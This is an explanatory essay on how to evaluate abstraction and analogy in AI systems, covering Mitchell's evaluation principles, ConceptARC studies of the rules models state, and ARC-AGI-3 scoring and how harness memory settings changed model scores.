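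### Clever Hans

Mitchell uses Clever Hans, the horse behind CLEVR's name, to explain what AI tests lack. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he seemed to do sums, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Sceptics suspected that his trainer was signalling the answers, but Hans could perform without the trainer, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

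In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst changed two other conditions. Hans, the horse, failed when the questioner didn't know the answer and when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been using tiny changes in the questioner's expression as a cue to stop tapping. Pfungst could not suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried.

Removing the trainer was a control that ruled out only one explanation. Asking Hans more sums would not have helped, because a questioner who knew the answers would still have revealed them. Training a network on RAVEN's answer choices alone was a control much like Pfungst's, since it separated two sources of information that normally appear together.

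### Methods from the study of babies and animals

In her NeurIPS machine-learning conference keynote, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, Mitchell (2025) recommends that AI researchers borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Her written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles.

The first is to be aware of one's tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that appears to grin happily, for example, is in fact terrified. The second, perhaps the most important in Mitchell's view, is to doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and to design controls for the alternatives. Besides Hans, she describes a long dispute about infants. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and most then reached for the helper. The researchers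 concluded that babies prefer helpful characters. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, babies preferred the puppet that had pushed it. The first author of the original study replied in 2015 that details of the new puppet shows might have hidden the climber's goal from the babies. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

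The third principle is to vary the test items. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy, including letter strings. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then rewrote the letter-string puzzles with invented alphabets. For example, if the alphabet begins m, t, b, x, k and mtb changes to mtx, then tbx should change to tbk. People did about as well on these as on the originals, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are now old, but the design is still useful because the human scores show that the new puzzles were not much harder in themselves.

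The fourth principle is to find out how a system gets its answers. One simple method is to ask it for the rule as well as the answer. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with ARC-like tasks.

The fifth is to separate competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it shows on a particular test. The psychologist Jean Piaget saw that babies under about nine months don't search for hidden objects, and concluded that they don't know the objects still exist. Later researchers argued that babies do know this but may forget to search, or be unable to coordinate the movements. Similarly, a 2024 study by Hu and Frank found that some small language models gave higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones but did badly when asked to judge grammar. In terms of Bayes' rule, controls lower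 the probability of passing without the concept, and removing extra demands raises the probability of passing with it, so a test needs both.

Finally, Mitchell asks researchers to study errors and to publish negative results. One study found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was unlikely text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. An accuracy score would not have revealed this pattern.

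Mitchell's 2026 article *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* most emphasizes robustness to variations and how a system solves its tasks.

### When a shortcut always works

One can reasonably ask what a system lacks if its shortcut always gives the right answer. The horse Clever Hans could answer correctly whenever he could see the face of someone who knew the answer, and Mitchell remarks that reading faces is more useful to a horse than arithmetic.

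By Mitchell's criterion, having a concept means being able to use it in varied contexts. This suggests that a system whose rule worked in all those contexts would have the concept, however strange the rule. Hans's method was a shortcut because it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The dispute is then about how widely a rule works, which experiments can help settle.

In her fourth principle, Mitchell calls for examining how a system gets its answers. She argues that knowing this helps people predict how the system will behave in new situations. This is a reason to examine the method even if only varied use matters. No test can include every context, so researchers can use evidence about the system's rule to help judge the cases they didn't try. This evidence adds to the test results, and a system with an unusual method could still pass.

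### Human rules as the standard

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to using human tests on machines at all. Mitchell partly agrees. A medical licensing exam, for instance, may be a good test of doctors but a poor test of a model that can recall the answers to thousands of similar questions. But she still uses puzzles designed for people, with added controls and variations. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, also recommend methods from research on animals, to avoid overstating or understating what AI systems can do.

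The objection is stronger when a test has an intended rule and marks other rules as wrong, because its scores then partly measure agreement with people. A machine that finds an unexpected rule to fit an ARC task's examples may have reasoned well, though not as a person would. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *PotARCin*, where some grid pairs they label invalid may fit another rule that also explains the examples.

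Agreement with people is relevant to Mitchell's question because she asks about humanlike abstraction, and wants to know whether people can rely on a machine to extend a concept as they would. Someone who asks whether a machine can form abstractions of any kind should give credit for a good rule that nobody intended. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) likewise discusses whether language models understand language "in any humanlike sense", which leaves open whether there are other kinds of understanding.

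### What closed domains leave out

Mitchell criticises the Structure-Mapping Engine, an analogy program, because it receives situations already divided into objects, properties and relations. People make these divisions as they go along and change them when an analogy requires it. Mitchell's example is Joe Biden's description of himself as a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders. To compare that with the Golden Gate Bridge, a program might treat "bridge" as an object, a property of an object, or a relation between San Francisco and Marin County.

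CLEVR makes these divisions in advance, which may remove much of what makes analogy difficult. Results on Bongard's hundred picture problems give a rough idea of how much. A 1996 program solved 41 of them from logical formulas that people had written to describe the pictures, while a 2006 program that started from the pixels could reliably solve only about 10. The programs differed in other ways too, but the human-written descriptions probably explain much of the difference in results.

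Mitchell accepts that a closed domain may fail to capture the real phenomenon, and notes that some researchers think general abilities can develop only from much richer data. Closed domains also differ in how much they leave the solver to decide. In ARC, the solver chooses which cells form an object, and in letter-string puzzles, whether to treat "pp" as one thing or two. *Unicode Analogies* (2023), which makes visual puzzles from written characters, cites Odouard and Mitchell to argue that understanding a concept deeply includes perceiving it in diverse material. But none of these puzzles can show that a solver who understands boundaries in a grid also understands trade barriers.

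### Harder tests and better tests

In 2021, Mitchell wrote that no AI system was "anywhere close" to forming humanlike abstractions. At the time, the best programs solved about 20% of ARC's hidden tasks. In a later post, *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, she doubted that larger language models, or models that could also process images, would solve ARC. She also reported that ChatGPT and GPT-3 had failed a question about which item was on top of a stack, though a reader soon commented that GPT-4 answered it correctly.

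The leading models now solve nearly all of ARC from a few examples per task, so Mitchell's complaint that neural networks need tens of thousands of examples for each new kind of problem no longer applies to them. However, they were trained on a vast amount of other data, probably including many ARC-like puzzles.

Mitchell's argument concerns what a score can prove, so it never depended on machines failing and would apply equally to a system that had the concepts. Critics could still say that she keeps raising the standard. In the same post, she wrote that a system able to solve ARC problems in general would be "a significant step" towards humanlike abstraction, and after models did well on ARC she asked for further evidence. The two positions are consistent, because a significant step towards humanlike abstraction can still fall short of it.

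Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) write in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that high performance across many forms of a concept would indicate a robust understanding of it. They don't say how many forms are enough or how high the performance must be, so a sceptic could always ask for more. The experiment with invented alphabets suggests that a sceptic can fairly ask only for variations on which people do about as well as on the original.

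In her keynote, Mitchell called for more rigorous evaluation instead of harder benchmarks. *PotARCin* follows this advice by using the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which are among the easiest. Beger and colleagues asked five models to use each task's rule in five ways, such as writing it as a program or repairing a faulty example. Models scored 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary ARC scores when a task counted only if the model succeeded in all five ways. Some of that drop is to be expected, because a model with an independent 90% chance of success at each of five uses would succeed at all five only 59% of the time.

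## Testing one concept in many forms, and asking for the rule

ConceptARC is a set of ARC-style tasks that puts Mitchell's demand for varied tests into practice. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, chose 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside", "same and different" and "count", and wrote ten tasks for each. Each task has three test inputs, for a total of 480. In 2025, Mitchell's group gave the same tasks to reasoning models and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. More than a quarter of the best model's correct grids came with a rule that the task's author hadn't intended or that didn't fit the examples.

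### Three forms of "same"

Three of the ten tasks on sameness show how much a single concept can vary:

- The grid contains several objects. The solver keeps those that have the same shape and removes the others.
- The grid contains lines. The solver keeps those that run in the same direction.
- A grey line divides the grid into two parts. If the parts are identical, the output contains both. If they differ, it contains only the left one.

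The solver has to compare outlines in the first task, directions in the second and whole patterns in the third. A program that checks two parts of a grid cell by cell could solve the third task but not the first, where the matching shapes lie in different places within one grid.

The original ARC uses all 16 concepts too, but its tasks aren't organised around them. If a system solves one ARC task that involves counting and fails another, the difficulty may have nothing to do with counting. Ten tasks that share a concept and differ in most other ways are better evidence of whether a system understands the concept. Moskvichev and colleagues admit that a few of their tasks can be solved by copying the input unchanged, but any one shortcut is unlikely to work for most tasks in a group.

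ConceptARC's tasks were also designed to be easy for people. ARC was so hard for the programs of the time that it hid differences between them. The first- and second-placed programs in the 2020 contest solved 21% and 19% of ARC's hidden tasks, but averaged 51% and 28% on ConceptARC.

### Scores in 2023

The table gives the percentage of test inputs solved for some of the concepts, with three guesses allowed. The 415 people saw coloured grids, while the programs and GPT-4 received rows of digits.

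| Concept | People | First place, 2020 | Second place, 2020 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend to boundary | 93 | 77 | 47 | 7 |
| Inside and outside | 91 | 57 | 10 | 10 |
| Same and different | 88 | 53 | 17 | 17 |
| Top and bottom, 3D | 93 | 50 | 3 | 20 |
| Order | 83 | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| Copy | 94 | 23 | 27 | 23 |
| Average of all 16 | 91 | 51 | 28 | 19 |

People scored above 80% on every concept. The winning program, Icecuber, had scores ranging from 77% on extending lines to 23% on copying objects, probably because its 142 hand-written operations suited some concepts better than others. The human average is slightly inflated because the researchers excluded 67 participants who failed very simple tasks or wrote nonsense when asked to explain their answers.

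People's errors were often near misses. In one task, a participant copied an object into the right place but deleted the original, which the rule required them to keep. The participant had clearly understood that the task was about copying, while Icecuber's answer to the same input showed no sign of that.

These machine scores are now outdated. In 2026, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, solved 87% of the test inputs with one attempt at each.

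### Asking models for the rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 inputs. (An earlier version was titled *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*) The models received each task either as digits or as pictures, with or without access to Python, and had one attempt. All three ran with medium reasoning effort, and o3 also ran with less. The human figure comes from first attempts in the 2023 experiment.

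| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

o3 did slightly better than people with text, but every model did far worse with images, as the image version of GPT-4 had in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*. Extra reasoning helped o3 with text (it scored 68.3% on the low setting) but not with images. Python helped with images because the models could use image-processing software to work out what was in the grid.

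Some of the differences in scores have little to do with abstraction. Claude would have scored 72.5% instead of 60.2% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. With text and Python, o3 scored 80% on the counting tasks and people scored 61%, but on tasks about cleaning up a pattern, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. Counting tasks often have very small outputs, while the clean-up tasks require reproducing most of a large grid without error.

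The researchers then sorted the stated rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the abstraction the task's author had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else. A wrong rule doesn't fit the examples. One team member classified each rule, a second checked it, and the group discussed doubtful cases. When four team members independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed on 85% of them on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70.

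In the next table, the middle four columns break down the correct grids. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, gives the share of all answers, right or wrong, that came with the intended rule. All the models could use Python.

| | Correct grids | Intended | Unintended | Wrong | Unclear or missing | Intended rule, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
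| Gemini, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Claude, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 | 57.5 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini, images | 5.8 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude, images | 6.9 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 | 3.0 | 14.4 |
| People, images | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 | at least 54.0 |

### A right answer from an unintended rule

In one ConceptARC task, each input is a row of coloured cells and the output is the single colour in the middle. Given the task as digits, Claude instead described finding the values that occur least often, sorting them, and returning the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits the examples and gave the right grid. Gemini stated a very similar rule and also got the right grid.

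In the row 2 5 7, each value occurs once, and 5 is both the second smallest value and the one in the middle. In the row 5 2 7, the middle value is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

Other unintended rules used features of the shapes. One task was to find which of several overlapping shapes lay at the bottom, and Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on the examples, and would have worked on the task's other test inputs, because the bottom shape tends to be partly hidden by the others. It would fail if a thin, sparse shape lay on top.

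A few of the classifications are open to dispute. Gemini answered one task on inside and outside by changing magenta cells to black if they touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues treat this as a substitute for the concept of containment. But being connected to the edge without crossing a barrier is close to a definition of "outside", and a mathematician might well prefer it. Gemini described cells where a person would describe objects, which may or may not affect how well the rule transfers to other puzzles.

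### How firm the comparison with people is

Among correct answers, 27% of o3's rules were unintended or wrong, against 7% of people's. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the rule was unclear or missing for nearly a fifth of people's correct grids. If all of those grids came from unintended or wrong rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since many people who solve a puzzle describe their rule badly, but the true figure could be well above 7%. The 2023 experiment also collected rules only from people who had solved the puzzle, so nobody knows what rules the others had in mind.

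The people and the text-based models also saw the tasks in different formats. People who had to solve the tasks from rows of digits might also start noticing which digits were larger, but nobody has tested this. When o3 was given images, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or wrong rule. This only partly addresses the concern, because o3 could use Python to turn the images back into numbers.

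The classes describe tendencies more than fixed strategies. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 inputs, the overall proportions were stable, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of inputs. o3 could often find the intended rule but did not state it consistently. It stated the rule in at least one of its four text settings for 86% of the 480 inputs, but for only 57% in the setting shown in the table. At least one person stated the intended rule for 99% of inputs, but that figure pools many people.

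### Why accuracy misleads in both directions

When the tasks are presented as text, accuracy includes correct grids that a model reached using unintended rules. o3 produced 75.6% of the grids correctly, but only 55% of its answers combined a correct grid with the intended rule. Accuracy would therefore overestimate its humanlike abstraction by about twenty points, though it is a suitable measure if only correct grids matter.

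With images, the opposite error is larger, and accuracy understates how often models find the intended rule. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of inputs but produced the correct grid for only 5.8%. For o3 the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%. These models often recognised what the task was about but got the size of the grid wrong, put an object one cell off, or confused two colours, and such answers score the same as those from a model that understood nothing.

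Ranking the models by accuracy also gives a different order from ranking them by the rules they state. With text input and Python, Claude was about twenty points behind o3 in grid accuracy but stated the intended rule just as often. Claude stated the intended rule for nearly 30% of its wrong grids, compared with 9% for o3.

### Failures of seeing and failures of reasoning

If a model misreads the grid, its wrong answer is weak evidence of how it reasons. Beger and colleagues judged that visual errors contributed to a wrong or inconsistent answer in 49% of o3's image tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. The gap between text and image scores also suggests a problem with perception. Without Python, o3 scored 77% when the tasks were given as text and 6% when the same tasks were given as images.

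Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. They argue that the gap between people and machines on ARC-like puzzles comes mainly from perception. They split the work into two stages. A model first described each picture in words without seeing the others, so the description couldn't contain the rule. It then solved the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions.

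They used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has small ARC-style grids, Bongard-LOGO has computer-drawn problems in Bongard's style, and in ACRE the task is to work out which objects make a board light up. GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. On ACRE, the score of a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, rose from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%, so most of the difference between the two models on ACRE seems to come from how well they perceive the images.

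Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors by hand and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. This figure depends on their choice to assign each failure to the first step that went wrong. A task where the model misread the grid and would also have failed to find the rule therefore counts only as a perception failure. Their results on a sample of 50 Mini-ARC tasks show how often this may happen. The descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, and the number of solved tasks rose by only 7. About half of the reduction in perception errors was thus offset by additional reasoning errors.

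The descriptions may also help because they give the model an extra step of work, and because the instructions tell it to look for the objects, colours and shapes that people notice. Deciding what counts as an object is part of the abstraction that Mitchell wants to test, so whether that step is perception or reasoning depends partly on how we define those terms.

GPT-4o's results on ConceptARC count against the claim that perception explains most of the gap. When Beger and colleagues gave the models the tasks as digits instead of images, GPT-4o solved only 14.6% and o3 solved 77%. That difference cannot come from reading pictures, though the text version still requires some perception, because the model has to find the shapes in the digits. There is good evidence that o3 and its contemporaries scored much lower on images mainly because of poor vision, but much less that better vision alone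 would have let GPT-4o solve the puzzles. Neither GPT-4o nor LLaVA-1.5 is close to current models.

### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

A weakness of this method is that a model may reach its grid in one way and then describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the rule given with it, and found that it did in 92% to 98% of the answers they could judge. They conclude that the rules are reasonable evidence of how the models solved the tasks.

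The check can't settle the most important cases, where an unintended rule gives the right grid, because the intended rule gives the same grid. Claude's answer to the middle-colour task fits both "return the second smallest value" and "return the middle colour", so Claude could have picked the middle cell and then written an odd description of it.

Wrong grids are more informative. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest shapes, breaking ties by the digits that stood for their colours. This rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid. A model that had used "top and bottom" would be unlikely to make that mistake. With text inputs, 52% of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule, or about 60 of the 480 inputs. Nearly all of o3's grids matched its stated rules, so it probably followed the unintended rules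 in most of these cases.

The same researchers also ran a preliminary experiment that didn't rely on a model's stated rules. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the first set and from 23% to 15% on the second. If the model treated the digits only as labels, the change should have made little difference. The drop is consistent with GPT-5.2 using the order or size of the numbers, but the model may simply be worse at reading grids made of punctuation. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would separate the two explanations better, because the input would still look familiar.

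### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the sorting of rules with 2026 models, so the best available figures are for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, models that are several generations old. Two studies from 2026 test related questions.

In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues asked for the rule as a Python program, which a computer can check without anyone interpreting it. GPT-5.4 wrote a program that passed all of a task's original examples in 639 of 800 attempts. In 113 of those 639 cases, it failed when asked in a separate conversation to create a new example of the same rule, and about two-thirds of the failed examples also violated the rule in its own program. So a model that states a rule correctly won't necessarily use that rule next time. Each request started a new conversation, so the model may also have inferred a different rule each time.

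The other study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), returns to varying the concept. Moskvichev and colleagues had doubted that a program could produce interesting variations without understanding the concept, but the study's generator comes fairly close to doing this. It combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, it might place red cells around and inside a yellow rectangle, select those inside and turn them green. If it selects the cells above some object instead, the task is about above and below. The researchers generated 100 tasks for each of the 16 concepts, with ten test inputs per task, and corrected the 6% that a reviewer found inconsistent or ambiguous.

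The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models they tested.

| Concept | Original ConceptARC | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 97.8 | 83.3 |
| Complete shape | 78.9 | 77.0 |
| Inside and outside | 80.0 | 58.0 |
| Order | 73.3 | 40.3 |
| Same and different | 95.6 | 36.3 |
| Count | 91.1 | 33.3 |
| Average of all 16 | 86.7 | 63.5 |

The original tasks have been public since 2023, so contamination may account for some of the drop. Mondorf and colleagues judged the new tasks to be no harder, but they based this on inspecting the tasks, not on testing people. For counting, at least, the solver has more to reproduce in the new tasks, because the count is drawn over the input grid, whereas the original tasks usually require only a separate bar. Without human scores for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the fall from 91% to 33% reflects a weak grasp of number.

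Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test inputs in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%, an inconsistency that one or two inputs per task would not show. Some failures may be mistakes in writing out the grid, and others may come from inferring a rule that works only on certain inputs. For 69% of the tasks, at least one model solved each of the ten inputs, so most tasks were probably solvable from the examples given.

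Mondorf and colleagues looked for traces of the models' rules in their internal activity rather than asking the models to state them. They recorded the activity inside Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read a task's examples. They then compared each task with two others, one with the same label and one with a different label, to see which produced more similar activity. At the layer where the pattern was clearest, tasks with the same action, such as recolouring or moving, were closer 73% of the time. Tasks with the same concept, such as "inside and outside", were closer 64.5% of the time, and chance would give 50%. The model therefore seems to group tasks more by what happens to the objects than by the concepts ConceptARC was designed to test. The researchers have not shown that it uses this grouping to produce its answers, which would require changing the internal activity and seeing whether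 the output grid changes too.

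## Interactive games, and how much of the score belongs to the software around the model

In the ARC tasks described so far, the solver has to work out a rule from a few given examples. In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, the solver has to gather its own evidence by playing an unfamiliar game. The best models scored below 1% at launch and close to 100% by September. Part of the rise came from better models and part from changes to the harness, the software that feeds a model its observations, keeps its memory and carries out its moves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

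### Games without instructions

According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3*, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

The player isn't told what the keys do, what the rules are or what counts as winning, and has to discover all three by playing. Models receive only a short prompt telling them that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win and how to reply. A game might open with an orange L-shape, a white tile and the purple outline of an L lying on its side. The player presses keys and finds that four of them move the orange L. Moving it onto the outline does nothing at first, but moving it over the white tile turns it by 90 degrees. It then fits the outline, and placing it there ends the level.

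Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers assume only core knowledge, including simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. They avoid letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing video games.

ARC Prize also checks that the games differ from one another. Two games are probably too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test applies Chollet's idea of measuring information by program length. In another check, random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. ARC Prize is more lenient about tutorial levels, and random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 tries.

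ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. To reduce the risk of overfitting, which it suspected had happened on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize made the public games easier and left out many of the mechanics used in the hidden games.

### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize tested 486 people in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. They received no instructions for the games and had about 20 minutes for each. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

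ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score combines the successes of many people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Scoring by the number of moves

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on action efficiency, which means how few moves a player needs compared with people. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of moves and takes the middle one as the baseline, *h*. If two people share the middle, it takes the slower. An agent that completes level *l* in *a* moves scores

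$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

If the baseline is 20 moves and the agent needs 40, its efficiency is 20/40, or one half, and its score for the level is (1/2)² = 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considered half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many moves as a person.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. If a game has *n* levels and the agent completes the first *k*, its score for the game is

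$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right),$$

with a score of zero for each level it doesn't complete. The technical report works with five levels, although it also requires games to have at least six. An agent that completes all five in twice the human number of moves scores 25% for the game. If it completes only the first three at that pace, it scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 10%. The first term in the formula prevents an agent from scoring more than 6/15, or 40%, for completing three levels, however quickly it does so. The overall score is the average over all games.

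An agent that completed only the tutorial level of every game, at the human pace, would score 1/15, or 6.7%. The models that scored below 1% at launch therefore seldom completed even the tutorial levels at that pace.

The formula counts only moves that affect the game. Models can reason for any length of time before each move, so the score penalises trial and error but not slow or expensive reasoning. ARC Prize paid the people it tested for the human baseline a $5 bonus for each game they finished, not for using few moves, so they may have used more than they needed. On the other hand, the baseline for a hard level comes only from the people who completed it, who were probably better than average at the game.

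### How discarded reasoning lowered scores

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, 0.50%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A much simpler system had scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a preview contest in 2025. It used a small convolutional network to predict which moves would change the picture, then explored as many of those as it could.

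In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI found this puzzling because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten commercial video games. The company's researchers looked through the model's attempts and traced much of the trouble to two features of ARC Prize's harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. In the invented game above, the model might work out that the white tile turns the L, then have to work it out again on the next move unless it had recorded that in its notes.

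Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, no more than 42 frames would fit. People need about 50 moves for one level of a public game, so the harness could have dropped the first frames by the end of such a level.

OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to use compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses these settings in training and in its own products. It did not publish a score for each change alone, so it's unclear which mattered more.

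The Decoder compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% from a few days earlier, which also appears in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The comparison is unfair to Opus 5 because ARC Prize's official scores are for the semi-private games, which are harder. Sol is better compared with the human average of 48%, which is for the same public games. With its reasoning kept, Sol was about ten points behind the average tester, whereas the official figures of 7.8% and 100% are about 92 points apart.

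### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses, both defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, using features from the model's developer.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the percentage scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

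| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the Standard harness's 62.7% run cost $26,098.

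With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model with its hidden reasoning switched off may do more of its reasoning in the visible reply, where the harness can preserve it. With low effort, some of that reasoning would be hidden, and the harness would not keep it. The adapter keeps the hidden reasoning too, and its scores don't dip at low effort.

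OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. Many reports, including one by The Next Web, compared this with Sol's 7.8%, but the two figures come from different harnesses. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

That is still a very large improvement, and the harness can't explain it. Sol scored only 38.3% even with OpenAI's preferred settings and the easier public games, while Astra scored 62.7% on harder games without those settings. So changing the model apparently made more difference than changing the memory settings, although it took both to get close to 100%.

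### Is a neutral harness a fair one?

ARC Prize says the two harnesses have different purposes. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game but leaves the choice of what to write down to each model. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

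OpenAI objects that the Standard harness withholds something its models have in ordinary use. The human tests strengthen this objection, because people remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. Giving every model the same restriction may also treat them unequally, since a model trained to rely on hidden reasoning could lose more than one that puts most of its thinking in its replies.

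The case for the neutral interface is that adapters differ between companies, so a higher score might come from better memory software rather than a better model. Readers can also inspect the notes a model keeps under the Standard harness, whereas ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves. But the interface is not completely neutral, because a model may use tools on its company's servers that ARC Prize can't observe, as the technical report acknowledges.

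In March, ARC Prize planned to use no harness for its official scores beyond the basic software needed to play. After OpenAI published its results in July, Chollet accepted general settings that were available to all customers and had not been made for ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder reports. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" between companies but thought it acceptable if testers reported the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

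The December results show why this is useful. The table uses the figures Faisal reports from ARC Prize's announcement, except for Claude Fable 5.2's adapter score, which comes from ARC Prize's results table.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

ARC Prize's results table lists one score per model but not the harness used. Its figure for Gemini 4 Argon, 97.46%, matches the adapter score Faisal reports, so the figure for Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score too.

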